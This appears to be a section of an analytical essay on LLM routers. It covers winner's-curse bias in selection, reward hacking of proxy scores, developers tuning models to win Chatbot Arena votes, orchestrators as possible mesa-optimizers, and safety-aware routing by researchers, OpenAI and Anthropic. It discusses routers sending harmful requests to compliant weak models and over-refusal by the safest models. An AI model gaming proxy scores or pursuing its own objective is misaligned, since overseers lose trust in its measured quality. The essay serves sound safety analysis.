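The router delivers only half of what its scores promise, yet it still beats a random choice, and a larger pool helps. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula for a different setting, in which an AI system proposes changes to itself and keeps the one that measures best. The winner's measured gain overstates its true gain by

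$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $h^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (0.56 for 2, 1.54 for 10, 2.04 for 30). In the table, $h^2$ is one half.

Router scores may be much noisier than that. If the error has nine times the variance of true quality, a router choosing among ten models gains 0.49 standard deviations and overstates the gain by 4.38. The router would still be slightly useful, but its operator would need to measure the chosen answers with fresh labels, rather than rely on the router's own scores, to estimate the gain accurately.

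Gao and colleagues prove a similar result. If true quality and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, average true quality always rises with the proxy score. In their experiments, true quality eventually fell as the proxy score rose, so this kind of error cannot fully explain what they observed.

### Errors that do harm

They think the main cause was that selection pushed the answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and a system optimized against it then writes answers far longer than anyone wants. A router with a fixed pool can't do this, because it can pick the most long-winded model but can't make that model's answers any longer.

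Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out which kinds of error make selection harmful. They study systems that pick the highest-scored of $N$ drafts, where true quality has an upper limit. Their results for large $N$ depend on how the errors behave:

| Error in the scores | Effect of considering more and more drafts |
|---|---|
| Normal | Quality keeps rising towards the best possible |
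| Laplace (large errors are more common) | Quality rises and levels off |
| Heavy-tailed (a few errors are enormous) | Quality returns to that of a random draft |
| Normal, but largest for bad drafts | Quality can fall below that of a random draft |

The last case could easily arise in a router. Suppose a pool contains one good model with a true quality of 1, which the router knows exactly, and nine poor ones with a quality of 0. The router's scores for the poor models have errors with a standard deviation of 3, perhaps because those models are new and have few votes. The router picks the good model only if all nine poor ones score below 1, which has a probability of about 1.6%. A random choice would find it 10% of the time. With only one poor model in the pool, the router would pick the good one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice.

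A designer can correct for this by subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each score. Subtracting 3 points from each poor model's score raises the chance of picking the good model from 1.6% to 42%. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a related idea to choose between drafts. On grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of ordinary selection rose and then fell as drafts were added, while the cautious method kept improving. OrcaRouter's exploration bonus adds to scores for uncertainty instead of subtracting, so an operator who wants to explore knowingly accepts some of this harm.

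Researchers disagree about how common harmful selection is. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall of true reward "an inevitable property" of a broad class of selection methods. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. The top eighth of answers by score were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving programming. That makes "inevitable" look too strong, at least for small numbers of candidates.

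In the same data, however, a short list of candidates did not always prevent harm. With three of the reward models, picking the higher-scored of just two programs was already worse than picking at random. By 32 candidates, the share of correct programs had fallen by 8 to 17 percentage points. If a score ranks answers backwards, using it to choose can do harm even with a pool of two models.

A dangerous score is also hard to spot without checking outcomes. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that selection is most vulnerable when the reward scores have heavy tails, which an operator could see without any labels. Gui and colleagues tested a simple measure of how widely the top scores spread and found that it predicted trouble worse than chance (0.355, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They didn't test the method from *Best-of-Tails*. Ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.972 and their own measure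 0.983, a difference within the margin of error. Both require answers that someone has marked as right or wrong. This suggests that checking whether a router ranks models correctly would catch most of the danger, provided that the operator checks each kind of prompt separately.

### When developers tune their models to the votes

This assumes a fixed pool of models, but developers keep changing their models. If a router follows votes, a developer who wants more traffic has a reason to train a model that wins votes. Gao and colleagues mention "adversarial" failures, in which the system being judged actively manipulates the proxy. They say their experiments didn't capture these failures because the models weren't capable enough, but in routing, the models' developers can manipulate the proxy themselves.

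Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, looked for such behaviour on Chatbot Arena, using data on about 2 million contests and 243 models. They report that Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The researchers disclose that many of them work at Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena.

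Part of the advantage from such testing is luck. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the highest-scoring one would seem about 10 points better than it was. In a post quoted by Willison, Arena answered that it publishes only the score of the released model. If that score came entirely from new votes, luck in the earlier testing would not inflate it. But if the versions differ in how well they please voters, the winner will continue to please them. Willison objects that Arena's answer ignores the incentive to submit dozens of versions and keep the best. According to The Decoder, Arena disputes that submitting several versions automatically gives an advantage. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* also defends showing some models more often, saying that LMArena does this for the best models regardless of who made them.

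Lasting differences between versions of a model affect a router trained on votes more than luck does. The router would be right to send more prompts to a version that wins votes by being more helpful, but it would also send more to one that wins by being more charming. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell when Arena corrected for style, which suggests that charm had helped it, though one case is little evidence about other models.

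Singh and colleagues also tested whether developers can train a model to win on Arena's kind of prompt. They trained a model on different mixtures of data, and raising the share from Arena from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena's prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They call this overfitting to Arena. Some of the gain may be real improvement at answering what people ask, and a test built from the same prompts can't separate the two. The experiment does show that training can greatly change a model's ability to win on such prompts, so a router's designers can't treat that ability as fixed.

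This weakens the skeptic's argument from small numbers. If 34 developers each tried 27 versions and submitted the one that won the most votes, the router would be making the last choice in a search through 918 versions. The limit on how far the answers can move would rise from 3.53 to 6.82 nats, which is more than the distance for the best of 1,000 drafts. The router would still choose among only 34 models, and most of the added pressure would come from developers competing for the traffic it assigns.

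Some designs give developers an even more direct role. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) proposes an auction in which providers predict how well their own models will do and bid for the prompt. The rationale is that a provider has better information about its model than a central router has. But a provider could also profit by exaggerating, so an operator who uses such an auction has to check the bids as well as the models. The paper therefore treats providers as strategic and allows for gaps between what a provider believes, what the operator measures and how the model performs.

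### Routers that write their own instructions

Some newer routers can give an answer that no model in the pool would give, so the skeptic's strongest point doesn't apply to them. ReCal's router, for example, consults other models but writes the final answer itself. Systems that coordinate other models like this, often called orchestrators, may also split a task into parts and decide what to ask each model. In the blog post *State of LLM Routers in 2026*, pakodas argues that the question is shifting from which model should answer a prompt to where in a longer task to use the expensive models.

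An orchestrator has far more options than a router. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows a shift of up to 10.8 nats, about three times the limit for choosing among 34 models, and an instruction of 20 words allows up to 216 nats. These are upper limits, and most instructions would change the answer much less, but an orchestrator doesn't have the low limit that a short list of models gives a router.

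The difference between a router and an orchestrator matters for the problems with votes. A router can send a user to a charming model only if the pool contains one, but an orchestrator trained on votes could learn to tell a plain model to sound warm and certain. It could also push answers outside the range that its reward model had learned to judge, which Gao and colleagues blame for the fall in true reward.

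Orchestrators also meet more of the conditions under which Hubinger and colleagues expect a network to develop its own search. Orchestrators work through varied tasks in several steps, can use the results of earlier steps, and may be large enough to plan. This doesn't show that any existing orchestrator has its own objective. ReCal is rewarded mainly for overlap with a known answer to a factual question, so pursuing a harmful objective is unlikely to increase its reward. But the argument that a router is just a classifier doesn't apply to orchestrators, and a company that upgrades from a router to an orchestrator shouldn't rely on tests it designed for the router.

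Alignment researchers seem to have written little about routers directly. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building many narrow AI services, instead of one general system, might make mesa-optimizers less likely, but they don't discuss the component that would assign work to those services. Not Diamond's *Networks of diverse models can aid alignment* addresses this gap, arguing that how models interface deserves as much concern as the alignment of each model, and that networks of models could offer new ways to audit and constrain AI systems. Not Diamond sells a router, so it has a commercial interest in networks of models.

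Its claim about auditing is still plausible for a router that only chooses. Such a router can log every score and choice, and an auditor can compare the choices with a random router's, as in the sycophancy test proposed earlier. Researchers rarely run such checks on anything except accuracy and cost. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) complain in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* that existing router benchmarks concentrate on general capabilities. An auditor could also read an orchestrator's instructions, which are in plain language, but would have no equally simple baseline to compare them with, because nobody knows what a random instruction would be.

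## What becomes of safety when the target leaves it out

If researchers rarely check a router for anything except accuracy and cost, differences in safety between the models can go unnoticed. Suppose a small and a large model both score 0.80 for quality on chemistry questions, and cost 1 and 10 units respectively. When a chemistry question asks for something dangerous, the small model gives harmful help 40% of the time and the large one 2%. The standard rule compares $0.80-\lambda$ with $0.80-10\lambda$. Neither expression includes the rate of harmful help, so the rule picks the small model at any positive $\lambda$.

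An operator could add a penalty for harm:

$$m^*(x) = \arg\max_m\,\bigl[\hat q_m(x) - \lambda\,\hat c_m(x) - \eta\,\hat h_m(x)\bigr]$$

Here $\hat h_m(x)$ is the predicted chance that model $m$ gives a harmful answer, and $\eta$ (eta) sets how much quality the operator would give up to avoid one. At a lambda of 0.01, the large model costs 0.09 more and lowers the chance of harm by 0.38, so the router picks it if eta is above 0.24. But suppose only one chemistry question in a hundred is dangerous and the router can't tell which. The large model then lowers the chance of harm by only 0.0038, and the router picks it only if eta is above 24. To get the large model picked, the operator must either treat a harmful answer as far worse than a wrong one or find a way to recognize dangerous questions.

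The labels can also favour the less safe model. An Arena visitor who asks for something harmful and gets one refusal and one answer will probably vote for the answer. A user who gets a refusal may also switch models, which counts against the model that refused if the router learns from switches. Cost slightly favours the model that refuses, because a refusal is short and therefore cheap.

### Where routers sent harmful requests

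Kassem and colleagues built a benchmark called DSC ("diverse, simple and categorized"). Most of its roughly 3,000 prompts are everyday requests or easy coding, maths and translation tasks, but it also contains 50 harmful requests and 200 prompts that include personal information. They used it to test three of the RouteLLM designs, trained on votes and judge labels, and two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out models. The table shows how often each router chose the stronger of its two models.

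| Router | Simple code | Simple maths | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| BERT | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92% | 100% | 48% |
| Random | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 32% | 70% | 69.3% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30% | 64% | 10% |

The matrix factorization router sent all the simple maths problems, each needing only one operation, to the strong model and nearly all the harmful requests to the weak one. In the safety test, the strong model was GPT-4o and the weak one was an early version of Mistral 7B. Mistral complied with every direct request for harmful help, while GPT-4o complied with none. At these rates, about 96% of the harmful requests would succeed with this router, compared with 50% under random routing and none if GPT-4o answered everything.

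Kassem and colleagues' explanation is hard to follow. They found that 45 of 48 harmful requests sent to the weak model closely resembled prompts in the training data, and they suspect tampering. But they also say that the labels for such prompts mostly favoured the strong model, which should have taught the router to send these requests there. A simpler guess is that GPT-4 refused similar requests on Chatbot Arena and lost the votes.

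The test used only 50 requests, so 4% is two requests. The 69.3% for Bedrock's Meta router isn't a possible share of 50, so it must come from a different count. The Bedrock results are also weak evidence about harm, because sending 90% of harmful requests to Claude 3 Haiku is fine if Haiku refuses them, and Kassem and colleagues didn't report how often those models complied. The researchers found no worrying pattern on the prompts with personal information.

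### Safety and usefulness rank models differently

*Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 12 open models and 38,869 prompts, about half of which tested safety. Each model answered under 12 different length limits, so a router could choose from 144 combinations of model and limit for each prompt. Foundation-Sec-8B, a security model from Cisco, ranked first for safety and ninth for usefulness, while Qwen3.5-27B ranked fourth for usefulness and ninth for safety. Qwen3-Coder-30B was most useful with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and safest with a limit of 120, probably because a safe reply is often a brief refusal.

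The next table shows how much of the gap between random and perfect choice each router closed. A negative number means the router did worse than random. "New sources" are datasets the routers weren't trained on.

| Router | Usefulness, familiar sources | Safety, familiar sources | Usefulness, new sources | Safety, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter-L | 52.9 | 72.0 | 49.6 | 47.3 |
| R2-Router | 49.4 | 39.1 | 32.5 | 0.3 |
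| RADAR (linear) | 44.9 | 27.4 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
| CARROT-KNN | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.1 | 1.2 |
| MIRT | 32.4 | 17.6 | 25.8 | −15.4 |

Zhang and colleagues designed SCRouter, and the others are earlier routers that use a single measure of quality. On new sources, most of the earlier routers kept much of their ability to find useful answers but lost nearly all their ability to find safe ones.

The earlier routers seem to have had safety labels in their training data, mixed into the single quality score. So the experiment doesn't quite test a target that leaves safety out, and a router trained without those labels might do worse. A low safety score also doesn't necessarily mean that users got dangerous help, because only 5,500 of the roughly 19,000 safety prompts concern harmful requests or cyber risk. Others test whether a model agrees with stereotypes or predicts people's incomes correctly.

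SCRouter predicts usefulness and safety separately. A small classifier estimates the probability $w$ that a prompt is safety-sensitive, and the router combines the two predictions before subtracting cost:

$$\hat Q = (1-w)\,\hat Q_U + w\,\hat Q_S$$

Suppose model A scores 0.90 for usefulness and 0.50 for safety, while model B scores 0.60 and 0.95. If they cost the same, the router picks B when $w$ is above 0.40. This formula penalizes an unsafe answer as much as a useless one. An operator who considers an unsafe answer ten times as bad should switch to B once $w$ passes about 0.06. SCRouter has a setting for cost but none for this judgement, although an operator could easily add one.

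Predicting the two qualities separately helped most. When Zhang and colleagues merged the predictors, the overall score fell by 11 points on familiar sources and by almost as much on new ones. The classifier is the weak point because it recognized 99.6% of safety prompts from familiar sources but only 74.2% from new ones, so the router treated about a quarter of unfamiliar safety prompts as ordinary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SCRouter is "not a safety guarantee".

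### A single safe model is hard to beat

Zhang and colleagues compare routers with random choice, which is a weak baseline. An operator worried about harm could use the safest model for every request. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) compared a router with that policy, using published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests. Their router predicted each model's chance of giving a harmful answer and picked the model with the lowest chance. They tested it on categories of request that it hadn't been trained on.

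Whether the router beat a single model depended on how that model was chosen. The best single model chosen using the test results gave no harmful answers in any test category and beat the router, but an operator can't see those results before choosing. When the single model was chosen using the training data, it gave harmful answers 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the router. With only two models to choose from, the averages were 23.0% for the single model and 22.3% for the router. In 91% of the two-model comparisons, the router sent every test request to the single model the operator would have picked anyway.

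These results suggest that most of the benefit comes from finding a safe model, and that choosing between models prompt by prompt adds little. They don't rule out SCRouter's approach, which has to handle ordinary prompts as well. A fair test of SCRouter would compare it with a simpler system that sends every prompt flagged by the same classifier to one safe model.

Using the safest model for everything can lead to more refusals of harmless requests, which measures of harm alone don't capture. The least harmful of the 44 models refused such requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. A router that minimizes only harm will favour such a model, and people with innocent questions about medicines or locks will get refusals.

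### Whether a safe pool makes the problem disappear

The skeptic from the previous section can reasonably reply that the router can't choose an unsafe model if every model in the pool meets the operator's safety standard. It would not have mattered where RouteLLM sent harmful requests if both models had refused them.

The reply is correct if each model meets the standard on every kind of prompt. If the models meet it only on average, a router can do worse than all of them, as the example of made-up sources showed. With $K$ models that each average at most $\varepsilon$, its rate of harmful answers has a much looser limit:

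$$\sum_x p(x)\,\max_m h_m(x) \;\le\; \sum_m\sum_x p(x)\,h_m(x) \;\le\; K\varepsilon$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of traffic made up of prompts of type $x$, and $h_m(x)$ is how often model $m$ answers them harmfully. The left side is the rate of harmful answers from a router that always picks the model most likely to answer the prompt harmfully. With ten models that each average 1%, that rate could reach 10%. A router trained on votes could move toward picking the more harmful models if voters dislike refusals.

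The tests also have to match how the service uses the models. A model that passes with short answers may fail with long ones, as the results for Qwen3-Coder suggest. A model may also respond differently when another model wrote the earlier part of the conversation. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) notes that the single-turn routers it surveys, including safety-aware ones, don't take earlier turns into account. An operator who adds a cheap model has to repeat the tests before the router can use it.

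A pass mark hides differences between models that pass. If one model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time and another 0.9%, both meet a 1% standard, and a router that prefers the cheaper one may increase harm ninefold. That is acceptable if the operator doesn't care about differences below 1%. It is harder to accept when the user is in distress, because answers can then be better or worse in many ways, and a pass mark captures few of them.

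### How ChatGPT routed signs of distress

OpenAI gave its router a safety aim a month after launching it. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), the company said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had selected. It said it chose these models because they follow safety guidelines more consistently and better resist attempts to get around them.

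By the end of September, some users who had chosen GPT-4o had noticed that a different model was answering them. On 28 September, Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" and confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. Turley said that ChatGPT switched models for single messages and only temporarily, and that it would tell users which model was active if they asked.

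The Decoder pointed out that Turley described the trigger as "sensitive or emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a user, lex-au (2025), makes the same complaint and also objects that OpenAI hadn't disclosed one of the models receiving the messages. A person could object to both the secrecy and the broad trigger and still agree that ChatGPT should respond differently to someone in crisis.

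OpenAI had some reason to switch models without asking. A person in acute distress may not be able to judge well which model to talk to, and might prefer one that agrees with everything. Asking permission at that moment could also do harm. But these reasons didn't require OpenAI to hide the switch from everyone whose message merely touched on feelings. A small label on the answer would have addressed much of the objection.

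The safety aim may also have conflicted with the router's other training signals. OpenAI trained the router partly on when users switched models. If a user goes back to GPT-4o after the router switches them to another model for safety, that looks like a correction, and a router that learned from it would stop making the safer choice. OpenAI could have excluded these cases from training, but it doesn't seem to have said whether it did.

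OpenAI changed this arrangement within days. On 3 October, it released a version of GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, that it said handled distress as well as the reasoning model. ChatGPT then began sending these conversations to Instant if the user had selected automatic routing or a model without reasoning. OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%.

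When OpenAI removed the router for free and Go users in December, it also removed this safety function for them, according to The Decoder. OpenAI justified this by saying the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks. The loss was probably smaller than it sounds, because automatic routing had been sending distressed users to an Instant model since October.

OpenAI's reasoning here puts the skeptic's reply into practice. Its clear advantage is that improving the default model also helps people whose distress the router misses, including those who hide it. If a router recognizes three quarters of distressed messages, the default model still answers the rest. However, the argument depends on safety benchmarks that OpenAI ran itself, and OpenAI saved money on the models it no longer had to use.

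### Sending flagged requests to a less capable model

By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were also moving risky requests in the other direction, from a stronger model to a weaker one. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that monitor for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the older GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI holds some cyber and biology requests for extra checks and lets the user retry with a faster model that may be less capable.

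Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar system for its Claude models:

| Model | Type of flagged request | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | May go to Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Biology with possible harmful uses | Goes to Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Some work on building frontier language models | Goes to Opus 5 |
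| Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 | Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Anthropic blocks the request |

Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 also fall back to Opus models. Anthropic doesn't recommend the Fable models for professional biology research because so many biology requests trigger the fallback.

This seems to contradict DSC, where the failure was sending harmful requests to the weaker model, but the danger has a different source. Mistral 7B was dangerous because it complied with such requests. A frontier model may be dangerous because its help is unusually good, so a weaker model with working safeguards can do less harm. When a user is in distress, how carefully the model responds matters most. No single rule such as "send risky prompts to the best model" covers all these cases, so a router must distinguish between kinds of risk.

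Falling back to another model also makes false alarms less harmful than a refusal would. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 95 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 91% of flagged requests are harmless. Refusing would leave the users who sent them without an answer, while switching models gives most of them a slightly worse one. This is probably the best practical argument for using routing as a safety tool.

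Anthropic tells the user each time it switches models and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. Turning off automatic switching doesn't bypass the check, because a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Annoyingly, text in a file or a search result can trigger a switch, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back.

Anthropic's original policy for Fable 5 was to make the model less effective on requests about frontier language model development without telling the user. Willison reports that after an outcry, the company apologized and instead switched these requests visibly to Opus 4.8. He welcomed the change but would have preferred no restrictions on these requests.

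### The case for expert orchestration

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which routing would do much more for safety than catch flagged prompts. In this system, called expert orchestration, independent judge models would assess many language models for factual accuracy, legality, ethics and other qualities. Routers would then use the assessments to send each prompt to a suitable model from an approved set. Six of the ten authors list an affiliation with Martian, which develops routers, so they have a commercial interest in the proposal.

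They argue that a company racing to release a general model has reason to play down its risks, while an independent judge has less reason to do so. They also argue that specialist models are easier to make safe. A model that only handles contract law receives a narrower range of questions, so testers can cover more of them. Fixing a mistake in that model doesn't affect a separate model for medicine, whereas fixing one area of a single general model often causes a fault in another.

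The argument about incentives is strong, provided that the judges are independent of both the router's seller and the models' developers. The argument about specialists depends on the router, because a routing mistake matters more when each model has a narrower range. Tests on contract law are weak evidence of how the legal model will respond to someone in despair, yet a router that looks only at the topic might send it that person's message because it mentions a divorce settlement.

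Quirke and colleagues also cite Condorcet's jury theorem, the formal basis for the earlier point that larger groups of voters are more reliable if each voter is usually right. The theorem assumes that voters judge independently, but language model judges are often trained on similar data and may make the same mistakes.

They also want users to be able to choose qualities such as legality or lack of bias for each prompt, which would be useful to a lawyer or a teacher. This would not protect against a user who wants harmful help and would choose the most permissive model. The operator would still have to decide which models to approve, so much of the safety would again come from the pool.

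*MultiTurnRoute* describes SafeRoute, a system that routes between two safety checkers instead of two chatbots. A small checker handles the easy cases and a large one handles the hard ones. The aim is to keep safety checks accurate without running the large checker on every case, so safety is the training target rather than something added to it.

### What companies and benchmarks test

Research on routing still treats safety as a side issue. Moslem and Kelleher sort routing methods into six groups, including methods based on difficulty, human preference and uncertainty. They have no group based on safety, though they note that some cascades include safety checks.

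The scores in RouterArena, RouteJudge and LLMRouter don't measure safety separately either. A router could rank first on all three while sending every dangerous request to the least safe model in its pool, because a harmful answer would lower its score only if a grader or voter objected.

System cards, developers' safety reports on new models, mostly cover the models rather than routers. In its summary of the GPT-5 card, OpenAI explains what it trained the router on, but says the card focuses on the fast model and the reasoning model, with evaluations of other models in an appendix. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) likewise describes an improvement to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often its router missed signs of distress or mistook an ordinary conversation for a crisis.

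The same two error rates, for false alarms and for dangerous requests that get through, matter for the newer fallback systems, but the companies' help pages don't give either. OpenAI expects its cyber classifiers to affect "a very small portion of traffic". Anthropic says its false alarms are rarest in biology, frontier model development and attempts to extract reasoning.
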